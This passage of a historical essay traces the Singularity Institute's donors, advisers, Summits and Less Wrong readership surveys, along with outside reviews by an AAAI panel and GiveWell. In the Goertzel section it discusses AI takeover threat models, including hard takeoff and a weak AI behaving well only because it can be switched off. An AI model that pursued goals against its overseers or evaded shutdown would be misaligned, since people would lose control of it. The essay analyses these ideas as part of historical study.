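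De Grey's cause was ageing, and his Methuselah Foundation funded research on repairing the damage it does to the body. He appeared with Pell and Peterson in a ten-minute film about the institute, which Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) announced in May. At the 2009 Summit he compared the Singularity with what he called the Methuselarity, the point at which medicine starts to extend people's lives faster than they age. The two causes had supporters in common, including Thiel, who had pledged $3.5 million to de Grey's foundation in 2006. People who hope to live for centuries have an obvious interest in whether machines cause human extinction this century. But de Grey's research was in biology, and we can learn little from his place on the board about how to give a machine safe goals.

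Peterson's organisation, Foresight, was older than the institute and in some ways a model for it. It had worked since 1986 to prepare the public for nanotechnology, and Yudkowsky found some of his early audiences at its gatherings. According to Rice's timeline, he hurried out a version of his design for a superhuman AI in time for one in May 2000. He spoke at another in 2003. Peterson was concerned with powerful technologies in general. At the 2007 Summit she discussed how people might guard against dangerous ones by open, decentralised methods, without putting everyone under government surveillance. This was a sensible view on safety to want on an advisory board, but it did not address the goals of self-improving machines.

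### Thiel and Tallinn

Donating money is better evidence of commitment than lending a name, though it can be hard to tell what the donor is committed to. Thiel first supported the institute through a matching drive that ran from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006. He promised to match other donations up to $100,000, and donors gave enough to receive the full match. His $100,000 was about three times what the institute had held at the end of 2004. Rice's timeline dates Thiel's appointment as an adviser to 13 February, six days before the drive closed. The institute planned to spend the money on more staff, another research fellow and the first Summit, which Thiel moderated.

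Thiel's name may have been worth as much to the institute as his money. Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* credited Emerson with turning a personal venture into a professional advocacy group, and described winning Thiel's support as his greatest success because of the "cachet that brings in monied circles".

The size of the later gifts is less certain. In May 2007 the institute announced a second challenge, for $400,000. Boing Boing described it as "backed by" Thiel and Fight Aging! as "funded by" him, which could suggest that he was putting up the full amount. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, a later profile, credits him with half, and Reinhart found only $125,000 from Thiel in the figures for 2007. Robert Zahra gave $123,000 that year, and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000. Thiel may have paid part of his share later, or other donors may not have given enough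 to claim all of it.

In 2010 the institute still depended heavily on Thiel. In the February 2011 interview that Open Philanthropy hosts, the staff said that $250,000 of the past year's income had come from him. If they meant calendar year 2010, he supplied about a third of all gifts. Live Forever Club puts the total from his foundation at more than $1,627,000, but MIRI's own page of leading contributors confirms only that the foundation has given at least $500,000.

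The New Atlantis, whose reporter attended the 2009 Summit, describes a panel with Thiel, de Grey and Yudkowsky. Thiel said that he had always wanted to be an entrepreneur and that, once he found out about the Singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world". That sounds like Yudkowsky, who said on the same panel that it had never occurred to him not to save the world. But in his own talk at that Summit, Thiel said he worried most that the Singularity would take too long to arrive. Because he feared stagnation and the institute feared a machine with the wrong goals, his donations could serve both concerns only as long as the institute was also trying to bring the Singularity about.

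Thiel and Yudkowsky's later quarrel fits this reading. By 2025 Yudkowsky wanted governments to stop the development of superhuman AI. That autumn, according to recordings obtained by The Washington Post, Thiel said in a series of private lectures that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, and named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples. It would be wrong to infer from this that Thiel was already hostile in 2006, or from his early gifts that he shared the institute's fears.

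Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, joined another donor, Edwin Evans, in matching up to $125,000 of gifts between December 2010 and January 2011. Both men appear on MIRI's list of people who have given at least $500,000, and Evans later chaired its board. Tallinn also spent several weeks in 2011 corresponding with GiveWell's co-founder about whether the institute deserved support, and in 2012 he helped found a centre at Cambridge to study existential risk, meaning threats to the survival of humanity.

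The philosopher Huw Price, one of Tallinn's co-founders there, recalled sharing a taxi with him in Copenhagen in 2011. Tallinn told Price that, in his pessimistic moments, he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than of cancer or heart disease. Tallinn thus shared the institute's central fear, and he continued to fund work on the problem.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel was nominally the institute's senior researcher, but he also held several other jobs. The Lifeboat Foundation's undated biography, *Dr. Ben Goertzel*, describes him as overseeing the institute's research while also serving as chief executive of Novamente, running a bioinformatics company and chairing another research institute.

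In December 2007 he published a paper in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* defending the idea of the Singularity against the computer scientist Drew McDermott. According to the abstract in the Singularity Institute's newsletter, he thought engineers could plausibly reach human-level AI by copying the brain, as Kurzweil had described, but he preferred to train AI systems with quite unhuman designs in virtual worlds.

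In the same newsletter, the institute tried to reconcile his approach with its own worries. It admitted to "obvious risks" in letting anyone build on OpenCog's code as the system grew more intelligent, but offered two reassurances. The early versions would fall far short of general intelligence, so the difficult questions could wait, and Bill Hibbard would argue in a forthcoming paper that a broad community could supervise such work better than "a small, insular team". The second reassurance was awkward for the institute, which had itself once planned to build a superhuman AI with a very small team.

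Goertzel's essay of October 2010 brought the disagreement into the open. He gave the name "Scary Idea" to the claim that anyone who moves towards advanced AGI without a design that is provably safe will very probably bring about the end of the human race. He could not find a careful written argument for the claim, so he put one together from what he had heard and read among the institute's people:

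1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine whose values are only roughly human would soon drift into something that has no respect for ours.
3. Once an AGI is intelligent enough, it may well improve itself so fast that humans cannot stop it. This is a "hard takeoff".
4. Unless the AGI had a provably friendly design at the start, a hard takeoff will very probably produce a machine that does not respect the right of humans to exist.

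Goertzel granted that the argument works if you accept the premises. He found the claim about random minds fairly plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection to other beings. He doubted that human values are fragile, because they have changed a great deal over history and differ between cultures, and he expected them to go on changing alongside the machines. He thought a hard takeoff possible but very unlikely before some AGI had plainly reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual enough for people to see it coming. He had no strong view on what would follow a takeoff by a machine that seemed friendly but had not been proved so, and he did not see how anyone else could have one yet.

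He also doubted that a provably safe AGI could exist. A mathematical proof applies to the real world only under certain assumptions, and someone has to choose those assumptions and define "safe". If the institute required a proof before anyone built an AGI, it might be requiring something that nobody could ever supply.

Goertzel proposed instead that researchers build early systems such as artificial toddlers, game characters, household robots and scientists' assistants, study their behaviour, including their ethical behaviour, and develop a theory from the results. In the meantime, he was more afraid of malicious people with early AGI systems than of the systems themselves. He had already presented much of this research programme to the institute's supporters. Reinhart's list of work for 2009 includes Goertzel's Summit talk, whose title presented virtual pets, robot children and "artificial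 bioscientists" as steps towards a beneficial AGI.

Goertzel's essay is strongest when it disputes the word "probably", because the argument for the Scary Idea needs several uncertain things to be true together. Suppose that a hard takeoff has an even chance of happening, and that a takeoff without a proof of safety has an even chance of ending badly. The chance of disaster by this route is then one in four. That is far from "very probably", so Goertzel would be right to reject the Scary Idea as he stated it. But very few people would board an aeroplane with a one in four chance of crashing. Showing that disaster is not highly likely does not show that it is safe to carry on, and Goertzel gave no argument that it is.

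His remark about changing values is also weaker than it looks, because humans, with human brains and needs, made the past changes. Values might not stay recognisable if a machine with neither took over the process.

Goertzel and the institute disagreed mainly about whether experiments on weak systems can teach us about strong ones. Goertzel assumed that they can, as in most of science. The institute worried that a weak system behaves well partly because it has to. A robot toddler with bad goals can do little harm, and its owners can switch it off, so its good behaviour is weak evidence about what a similar machine would do once nobody could switch it off. But a theory with no systems to test it on can go wrong without anyone noticing, and in 2010 the institute had no such systems and no proof, so neither side had reason to trust the other's method.

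Goertzel believed in the Singularity, expected AGI and took machine ethics seriously, but he rejected the claim that made Friendly AI urgent.

### The Singularity Summits

Speaking at a conference is the weakest of the five ties, but the Summits did more than anything else to associate the institute with famous scientists.

Stanford University helped put on the first Summit, on 13 May 2006. When Fight Aging! called the institute the main force behind the event, Emerson wrote in to say that this was only partly accurate. He said it was a Stanford event, organised by the university's Symbolic Systems Program, which teaches students about minds and computers. The institute was one of several co-sponsors, along with another Stanford centre, Kurzweil's website and Thiel. The institute gave a different account two years later, when *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration* named Emerson,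 Kurzweil and Thiel as the founders.

Both accounts can be true, since the people who think of an event are often not its formal hosts. But they served different purposes, because in 2006 the institute was a small charity that gained respectability from Stanford's name, and by 2008 it had a successful conference to take credit for. Stanford's involvement shows that one of its programmes thought the subject fit for public discussion, not that the university endorsed the institute.

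From 2007 the institute ran the Summit itself. *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (2007) advertised seventeen "outstanding thinkers" over two days at the Palace of Fine Arts. The announcement's subject line also gives a $50 price, so Reinhart seems to have been wrong to write that the conference was free until 2008.

The summit programmes grew broader over the years. *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, the announcement of the first meeting, lists Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Max More beside the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, the novelist Cory Doctorow and Sebastian Thrun, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory. In 2010 the speakers included Irene Pepperberg, who studied intelligence in parrots, and the magician and debunker James Randi. In 2011 they included Ken Jennings, a quiz champion who had just lost to an IBM computer on television, and David Ferrucci,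 who had led the team that built it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker spoke in 2012. Speaking at a summit does not show that Kahneman or Pepperberg expected an intelligence explosion.

The organisers also invited people they knew would disagree. Bill McKibben, who spoke in 2006, had written a book against using technology to remake human beings. The science journalist John Horgan spoke in 2008, a few months after publishing a long dismissal of the Singularity in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. The magazine's executive editor, Glenn Zorpette, was on the same programme. Robin Hanson spoke in 2009 and 2012, after a long written debate with Yudkowsky in which Hanson argued that no single AI was likely to race ahead of the rest of the world.

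The most interesting sceptic was Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds and self-reference. He had worried about these ideas for years, and in 2000 he organised a symposium at Stanford on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity, with Kurzweil among the speakers. In his talk at the 2006 Summit, "Trying to Muse Rationally about the Singularity Scenario", he criticised his colleagues as much as Kurzweil. He had asked scientists he respected what they thought of such predictions, and most of them dismissed the whole subject without looking at it closely. Hofstadter thought this was irresponsible, because if there was even a modest chance that machines would soon displace humans, scientists ought to examine the claim in detail and say where it went wrong.

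He did not think Kurzweil had made the case. In an interview with *American Scientist* the next year, he said the books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec mixed good ideas with crazy ones so thoroughly that it was very hard to separate them. He supposed machines would eventually surpass humans, but he took no pleasure in the thought and said he would not want to be around to see it.

Hofstadter was not a supporter, but he thought the subject worth discussing. The institute used the more favorable part of his view. *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* includes his statement that the idea raises vital questions. He did think so, but a reader who saw his name only there would be unlikely to guess what he thought of the answers.

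Rodney Brooks of MIT, one of the world's leading roboticists, objected to the idea of an intelligence explosion, the event that the institute existed to make safe, in his 2007 talk "The Singularity: A Period, Not an Event". He had no doubt that machines could become intelligent, since he regarded people as machines too. But he expected the change to take a long time, during which people would alter themselves and their societies as well as their robots, with no single moment when a machine suddenly became intelligent and surpassed everyone. The 2011 talk by Michael Shermer, the editor of *Skeptic* magazine, was mostly on a different subject, a "social singularity", by which he meant the gradual development of a more open and peaceful global civilisation.

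The institute deserves some credit for inviting eminent sceptics to speak at the Summit, because a group that wanted only praise would not have done so. The institute also benefited, since each sceptic made the Summit look more like a scientific meeting and less like a rally, and made the next eminent guest easier to recruit.

Some speakers came to meet the other guests. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the 2010 Summit, the year they founded the AI company DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. They needed an investor who would take the idea of building AGI seriously, and Hassabis used the event to get an introduction to Thiel. Thiel's venture fund became one of DeepMind's first backers.

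## Who took part: surveys, participants and reporters

Most of the people around the institute read Yudkowsky's essays, argued about them online, bought tickets to the Summit and occasionally sent money. Most were neither famous nor rich. There was no membership list because nobody had to join, so the best evidence about them comes from three surveys of readers of Less Wrong, the rationality blog Yudkowsky set up in 2009. Participants' recollections and reporters' accounts of their visits cover some of what the surveys left out.

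### Why an AI charity taught people to think

From 2006 Yudkowsky wrote for Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with Robin Hanson. His posts covered probability, evolution, quantum physics, common mistakes in reasoning, and why human values would be hard to put into a machine. Readers call the collection the Sequences. It became the core reading of Less Wrong, where much of the discussion had nothing to do with AI.

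Even loyal supporters wondered whether the work on rationality was a good use of the institute's time. One of them, Joshua Fox (2013), wrote *The Singularity Wars* as a guide for people confused by the various organisations. He thought the work had been a highly successful tactic for finding researchers and organisers, but he called it a distraction as a strategy for saving humanity from AI.

Muehlhauser, by then the institute's director, replied in the comments that the choice had been deliberate. He said that when the institute wrote about advanced technology, it did not find enough people who could think about the future "in non-crazy ways". He quoted Yudkowsky as saying that after years of getting bogged down he had "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists". This is a joking reference to programming, where a recursive program handles a hard problem by first solving a smaller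 one that the answer depends on. Yudkowsky wanted to persuade people about AI, and decided he first had to teach them how to judge an unfamiliar argument. Muehlhauser said the institute went back to AI once Yudkowsky had gathered enough rationalists.

Fox conceded the main point, that the rationality work had done a much better job of bringing in good people. He had found the institute's website by chance in 2005 and had assumed that other people would too, which he now put down to "one of those biases". Muehlhauser granted that the older writings on AI had attracted some useful supporters, including Fox and the donor Edwin Evans, but said there had been too few.

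Directors tend to describe their organisation's detours as plans, so Muehlhauser's account needs support from other sources, and it has some. Yudkowsky planned as early as 2003 to attract talent with a book on rationality, six years before Less Wrong opened. He also said later that the institute had grown faster and attracted more interesting people since he began to explain the basics. The evidence from donations is less clear, since they fell between 2010 and 2011 before rising by half in 2012.

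The survey organiser tested whether the essays had made anyone more rational by asking respondents for a historical date and for their confidence in the answer. In 2011 the question was when Newton published his *Principia*, and respondents were better at judging their own accuracy than members of the general public had been in an earlier experiment with different questions. In 2012 it was when Thomas Bayes was born, the clergyman whose theorem on probability is a favourite subject of the site. People who were about 50 per cent sure of being within twenty years were right only 17 per cent of the time, and long-standing members did no better.

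One question is a poor test, because everyone can make the same mistake on it. The organiser suggested that people had guessed too late a date because Bayesian statistics seem modern. Neither result settles whether the training worked, but the second should have worried anyone who thought the institute had found a way to train people to think unusually clearly.

### Harry Potter and a house in Santa Clara

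Yudkowsky's most popular recruiting tool was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a piece of fan fiction he began publishing online in 2010. In it Harry, raised by a scientist, investigates magic by experiment. The story had led 18 per cent of the 2011 survey's respondents to Less Wrong, and 22 per cent of the 2012 survey's. Blogs brought slightly more, but those referrals were spread across many sites. Muehlhauser's blog, Common Sense Atheism, sent the most in 2011, with eighteen respondents.

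The novel also had more readers than the essays it was meant to advertise. By late 2012, 56 per cent of respondents had read every chapter published so far, while about a quarter had read nearly all of the Sequences. Another 8 per cent did not know that the Sequences existed.

Some of the novel's readers later worked for the institute. The Singularity Institute's December 2012 newsletter thanked Ethan Dickinson, a volunteer who was transcribing videos of that year's Summit. He first became interested in rationality through the Harry Potter story and offered to help several years later. One talk he transcribed, about training people to be rational, nearly brought him to tears.

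People who wanted to be more involved could go to California. In the summer of 2009, the institute hosted about fifteen Less Wrong readers, who lived and worked together in a large house in Santa Clara, south of San Francisco. That winter it opened a Visiting Fellows programme, which took people throughout the year. The fellows helped with research and other projects, and the institute could assess them over time as possible employees. Not everyone who stayed with the staff came to agree with them. A Less Wrong reader's list of able people who disagreed with Yudkowsky included Katja Grace, a former visiting fellow.

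At the end of 2012 Muehlhauser wrote in the same newsletter that the institute had spent twelve years mostly on building a movement, and that it could now find qualified researchers if it could afford to hire them. The institute announced four new research associates: a student of biomathematics in Vienna, a mathematics graduate from Stanford, a mathematician at Google and a retired computer scientist from Wisconsin. Not all of them had been recruited through Less Wrong. The Stanford graduate, Marcello Herreshoff, had worked with the institute on and off since 2007, two years before the blog existed.

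### The three surveys

A blogger who wrote as Yvain, and later as Scott Alexander, organised the surveys. Yvain (2009) published the first figures, based on 166 replies, in *Survey Results*. The second survey was open for 33 days in 2011 and the third for 23 days in 2012.

| | 2009 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 166 | 1,090 | 1,195 |
| Women | 3% | 8% | 10% |
| Median age | 25 | 25 | 26 |
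| Atheists | 85% | 83% | 83% |
| Signed up for cryonics | 3 people | 47 people | 44 people |
| Median date for the Singularity | 2067 | 2080 | not reported |

The respondents were overwhelmingly young men, and most were white. In 2011, more than 40 per cent were students. About a third worked in or studied computing, and another 16 per cent were in the hard sciences. Only 43 people, or 4 per cent, gave AI as their field. In 2012, when the organiser offered a longer list of professions, 29 per cent chose practical computing, 6 per cent academic computing and 3 per cent AI. The first survey, in 2009, has no published totals for occupation, but one reader commented that most people seemed to be in computers or engineering.

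The respondents were self-selected. For the second survey, Yvain (2011) posted an open invitation, *2011 Less Wrong Census Survey*, and promised to upvote anyone who took part and left a comment saying so. Upvotes raise a user's karma, or score on the site. Several people who had previously only read the blog opened an account to say they had completed the survey. This method reaches people who like Less Wrong and like taking surveys, but it misses anyone who read a few essays, disliked them and left.

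Most of the figures hardly changed between 2009 and 2011, even though the number of replies rose more than sixfold. The organiser took this as a sign that he was measuring the opinion of a real community and not of one random group. A reader objected that newcomers were not independent of earlier members, since people tend to bring in others like themselves. The objection is fair, but it matters only if the surveys are used to estimate what rational people in general believe. The stability is still reassuring if they are used to describe this particular community.

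Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future doctors will revive them. Yudkowsky had argued for it, but fewer than one in twenty of his readers had signed up in any of the three years. Far more said they were still considering it. In 2011 the mean estimate of a frozen person's chance of revival was 21 per cent, and the median was 10 per cent.

Among respondents in 2013, newcomers put the chance of revival at 21 per cent on average and experienced members at 15 per cent. Yet none of the newcomers had signed up for cryonics, compared with 13 per cent of the experienced members. The experienced members may have been more willing to pay for a small chance of a very large benefit, or they may have had more friends who had already signed up.

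The dates for the Singularity are the weakest figures in the surveys. In 2011, respondents were asked for the year that the Singularity was equally likely to fall before or after, and told to leave the space blank if they thought it would never happen. The median answer of 2080 therefore excludes the firmest sceptics.

The wording also left unclear whether respondents should assume that a Singularity will happen. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it ever will and that, if it does, any year between 2020 and 2120 is equally likely. If they assume that it happens, their median date is 2070. If they include the 40 per cent chance that it never does, the total probability reaches 50 per cent five sixths of the way through that period, in about 2103. These dates are 33 years apart, while the medians of the 2009 and 2011 surveys differ by only 13, so the change in the median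 is weak evidence that the community had become more cautious.

Another worry was anchoring, the tendency to give an estimate close to a number one has just seen, because an earlier question had mentioned the year 2100. One respondent described reading a warning about this, trying desperately to think of other years, and entering 2100 anyway. Yvain changed the order of the questions after the first 104 replies and later found no significant difference between the two groups. But his test compared averages, and it could easily have missed a real effect because a few people had entered years in the very distant future. He had himself called the average of these dates useless for that reason.

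Even with these faults, the answers are evidence against a common suspicion among critics that futurists expect the Singularity just in time to save themselves. The median respondent in 2011 was 25 and could expect, without new medicine, to live until the 2060s, about two decades before the median date given for the Singularity. Some respondents may have been counting on new medicine, since on average they gave a 24 per cent chance that someone now living would reach the age of 1,000.

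### Readers who were not supporters

These surveys covered the readers of a blog, who had come for many reasons and were not necessarily followers of the institute. One respondent in 2012 described the site as a place where AI theorists and people interested in social skills failed to notice each other.

Most readers did not rank the danger from AI first, although it was the reason the institute existed. In 2011 the organiser asked which catastrophe was most likely to kill more than 90 per cent of humanity. An engineered pandemic came first with 18 per cent, and unfriendly AI came second with 16.5 per cent. In 2012 AI fell to third with 13.5 per cent, behind an engineered pandemic and environmental collapse.

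One reader thought the 2011 figure for AI looked bad for the institute, since 38.5 per cent of respondents had read at least three quarters of the Sequences. Another pointed out that if 83.5 per cent had chosen AI, people would have called it groupthink. Both had a point. The question asked only which disaster was most likely, so someone could have answered "pandemic" and still believed that AI deserved more attention. But a group of people already convinced by the institute would surely have chosen AI more often.

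Opinion was closer to Yudkowsky's on some other subjects. Yvain reported that in 2009, 85 of the 114 people who had a view about the Singularity preferred Yudkowsky's version to Hanson's. People who had read more of the essays were also more likely to accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Yudkowsky had argued for it at length, though the case for AI safety doesn't depend on it. The survey can't show whether the essays persuaded these readers or whether people who already liked such ideas kept reading.

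Readers and supporters differ most plainly in whether they give money. In 2012 the organiser asked respondents how much they gave each year to the institute and its new offshoot, the Center for Applied Rationality. The 961 who answered gave an average of $309, which implies a total of about $297,000, but at least three quarters of them gave nothing. The answers varied so widely that a few large gifts must account for much of the total. The institute alone received just over $1 million in gifts that year, so at least two thirds of that came from people who did not take the survey or did not answer the question.

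### What the reporters saw

Journalists usually met a different set of people. In 2006 the San Francisco Chronicle presented the first Summit as a coming-out party for transhumanism in the Bay Area. The description was reasonable, given that Kurzweil, Bostrom and Max More were on the afternoon's programme, but it emphasised a much broader enthusiasm for technology over the institute's own worry about the goals of machines.

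Forbes covered the 2009 Summit in New York and reported more than 800 attendees at $498 each. Students and programmers on student budgets are unlikely to have made up most of the audience. Among respondents to the 2012 survey who gave an income, the median was $35,000 a year. At that income, a full-price ticket would have cost nearly four days' pay, excluding hotel and flight.

The New York Times's long article on the Singularity in June 2010 opened at Singularity University, where Google's co-founder Sergey Brin appeared via a robot before about forty people on a nine-day course that cost $15,000. Wealthy people in Silicon Valley did take an interest in these ideas, but the scene came from Kurzweil's university and could easily have led readers to think that the whole subculture was rich. Only 12 of the respondents in 2012, or 1 per cent, called themselves independently wealthy, while 81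 were unemployed.

An NPR reporter who visited the institute in 2011 found it using apartments in Berkeley as offices. This fits the small payroll on the institute's tax returns. It is also closer to the memories of participants, who recall researchers, visitors and volunteers working in ordinary flats and houses, where some of them also lived.

The reporters had some excuse for confusing these groups. A commenter on Fox's guide said the distinctions had confused him even though he had followed the groups for years. Fox himself kept typing the wrong web address for the institute and landing on the site of the Self Insurance Association of Illinois. He had also heard people who had attended Singularity University say they had been "at Singularity last week", as someone might say "at Harvard".

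Geography added to the distortion, because all four outlets were American and reported from New York or the Bay Area, where the events and offices were. About 45 per cent of the survey's respondents in 2012 lived outside the United States, many of them in Britain, Canada, Australia and Germany. A reader in Helsinki who discussed decision theory online every evening was part of the subculture, but journalists would not meet him at an event in the Palace of Fine Arts.

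### How many people were there?

The figures for the Summit audience do not fit together very well. Forbes reported 800 people and a ticket price of $498, which would have brought in about $400,000. The institute's whole programme income for 2010, including sponsorship, was $159,000, enough to cover about 320 full-price tickets. The years differ, but most likely Forbes gave roughly the right attendance and the official price, and many of the audience had discounts or free entry.

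The Summit audience also can't be treated as representative of the institute's supporters. Fox thought the Summit had always been closer in spirit to Singularity University than to the institute, with speakers talking about whatever technology interested them. Another supporter said it had been bizarre to give stage time to people who did not really agree with the institute. If the speakers' interests and views varied this much, the audience's probably did too.

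The surveys of 2011 and 2012 allow a better estimate of the number of Less Wrong readers. The method is similar to the one biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, in which they mark and release one catch, then count the marked fish in a second. The organiser estimated that about 900 of the people who answered in 2012 had already been readers in 2011, and that about 500 of those had taken the earlier survey. If the 2011 survey therefore reached roughly five ninths of readers, its 1,090 respondents imply a total of about 1,960.

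The true number was probably higher. The method assumes that everyone is equally likely to answer, but people who enjoy filling in long forms will answer both surveys, which makes the first look more complete than it was. The estimate also excludes casual visitors who never saw the invitation.

About half of the respondents to the 2012 survey only read the site. Roughly 600 had posted or commented, although by a separate count 1,390 accounts had at least ten comments each. Some of the account owners had left by the time of the survey, and others had ignored it. Only 320 respondents had ever been to a meetup.

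Donors were the smallest of the three groups. If at least three quarters of the 961 people who answered the question about money gave nothing, at most about 240 gave anything. Donors who did not read the blog, presumably including Thiel, would add to that number, but there were probably not thousands of them, because the institute had long depended on a few large gifts.

A reasonable guess is that in 2012 a few hundred people, out of a readership of two or three thousand, gave money, volunteered or attended meetings. The Summit drew several hundred more, and nobody seems to have asked how many of them also read Less Wrong. These numbers were tiny compared with Kurzweil's audience. When Muehlhauser called the community "large enough" in the December newsletter, he meant large enough to supply a handful of mathematicians, which takes far fewer people than a movement does.

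The surveys probably undercount the people at the centre of the community. The organiser knew some who had arguably built their lives around it but had never taken the survey. One friend had missed it because she spent her time in the chat channel, and another mostly just went to the meetups.

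## Two outside assessments: the AI society's panel and GiveWell's review

In the years when the Less Wrong surveys recorded what the blog's readers believed, two outside inquiries addressed some of the same questions. A panel of AI researchers considered whether machines might suddenly surpass humans, but did not examine the institute. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and was not an AI researcher, examined the institute closely.

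### A panel of AI researchers

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research set up the panel in 2008 while president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists twenty-five participants, including both chairs. Wallach and Allen (2009) gave the same names on their machine ethics blog, in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. Most participants were leading AI researchers, such as Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz and Andrew Ng.

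None of the panel's twenty-five members was on the institute's staff, on its board or among its known advisers, even though half of the institute's advisers in January 2008 worked in AI. The closest any member came to a connection was Sebastian Thrun, who was listed on the programme of the first Singularity Summit. The panel was therefore independent of the institute, but no member had the job of explaining the institute's argument.

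The panelists worked in three groups. According to Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, the groups dealt with near-term opportunities and concerns, more speculative long-term outcomes, and legal and ethical questions. The panelists talked by e-mail and telephone for several months and met at the end of February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) announced that the chairs and six other panelists would present highlights in a one-hour public session that July at an AI conference in Pasadena.

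The chairs published an interim report in August. Asilomar was already famous among scientists because molecular biologists had met there in 1975, during a moratorium on some of their research, to discuss the dangers of altering genetic material. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, hoped to produce a report as crisp as the biologists', but thought the two situations were otherwise different. The biologists had urgently needed to deal with a new power, while AI had progressed steadily, at a pace that people in the field openly called "somewhat disappointing".

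### What the panel concluded

The long-term group reviewed earlier writing on an intelligence explosion. The panel was on the whole sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control over intelligent machines. The group suggested that AI researchers tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were and explain why scientists felt comfortable.

The panelists still agreed on the value of research into methods for understanding and verifying the full range of a complex system's behaviour, so that the system would surprise its users less often. Some also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish its possible forms, to find out how likely and dangerous each one was.

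These recommendations are hard to reconcile. If researchers still had to define an intelligence explosion and work out its likelihood, they were in a poor position to reassure the public about it. A scientist can reasonably doubt a vague prediction and also want to study it, but reassuring the public requires an argument, and Horvitz and Selman did not publish one. The closest their report comes is citing the slow pace of AI research. That is a fair reason to doubt that an explosion was close, but it has little bearing on Good's question of what would happen once machines could do the research themselves.

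The chairs also left the institute out of their description of the worried side. They named Kurzweil as the best example of the utopian view, and traced the fear of catastrophe to popular novels and films about robots that escape control. They mentioned Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, but not Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Omohundro. The institute feared a machine that harmed people while competently pursuing the goal its makers had given it. The panelists may well have discussed this at Asilomar, but the chairs did not address it in print.

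The other two groups were more specific. The near-term group wanted AI systems that could explain their reasoning and uncertainty, and smoother handovers of control between machines and people. It worried that criminals or hostile governments might build malicious software that studied people for a long time and then secretly acted against them. The panelists knew of no such case but recommended researching defences in advance. The third group asked who should be liable when an autonomous system makes a serious mistake, for instance in medicine or in aiming weapons, and how machines that seem to care about people would affect them.

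John Markoff reported on the panel in the New York Times in July 2009, before the interim report came out. His article, headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", opened with researchers debating whether to limit work that might lead to a loss of human control. It later reported that they generally discounted the idea of a highly centralised superintelligence. The experts had met partly because they thought the public was too alarmed, but the headline on its own gave the impression that they were alarmed themselves. Still, AAAI lists the article on its page about the panel.

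The panel's opinion is good evidence of what eminent AI researchers thought in 2009, though the chairs published no vote and did not say how many members disagreed. In his later lecture slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had felt no great urgency and had found the warnings, which came from outside AI, too alarmist. Five years later, he reported, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had started to work. If the panel was comfortable because progress was slow, it makes sense that faster progress made researchers less comfortable.

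The final report seems never to have appeared. A scholarly book on the Singularity reprinted the earlier text in 2012 as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, with an added commentary. The commentator saw no need for anyone to "cry in the wilderness", because more and more people would join the effort over time, "mostly for happy reasons".

### GiveWell's first look

In its early years GiveWell concentrated on fields such as international aid, where it could often measure results. Donors kept asking about the institute, so in June 2010 Karnofsky published a short GiveWell post, *Singularity Summit*. He wrote that he knew the subject only from two blogs and from talking to Michael Vassar. He thought the risks and benefits of AI were enormous and that it was "a shame that many laugh off such discussion", but he did not think the institute was a strong choice for a donor. He planned to attend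 that year's Summit and said he might change his mind.

Paul Crowley, a supporter of work on such risks, replied that even a small reduction in the risk of extinction could do more good than the best conventional charity. Karnofsky accepted the literal claim but said no one had shown him a project that would reduce the risk. He feared a "Pascal's Mugging". In that thought experiment, a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify paying.

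The philosopher Nick Beckstead defended acting on small probabilities by comparing it to voting. One vote in an American swing state might have a one in ten million chance of deciding an election, yet voting is not foolish. An effort with the same chance of cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would reduce that risk by one in a billion on average. With seven billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving seven lives, before counting future generations.

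Karnofsky accepted this arithmetic. He said he would pay to avert a one in a billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figures, but he had no basis for any figure in the institute's case, only a story that seemed very unlikely. Beckstead answered that a person can be unsure of a probability and still be confident that it is above some low threshold. That is true of many risks, but the institute's case requires this confidence about two probabilities, that of the danger and that of this particular charity reducing it. Karnofsky doubted the charity's effect much more than the danger.

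In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff. According to the transcript hosted by Open Philanthropy, they agreed with him that a tiny chance of success was not a good enough reason to donate, and said that others made that argument on their behalf. They also had no immediate plans for using more money, though a project to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. Karnofsky therefore asked himself whether to tell existing donors that the institute was, in stockbrokers' terms, a "hold" or a "sell".

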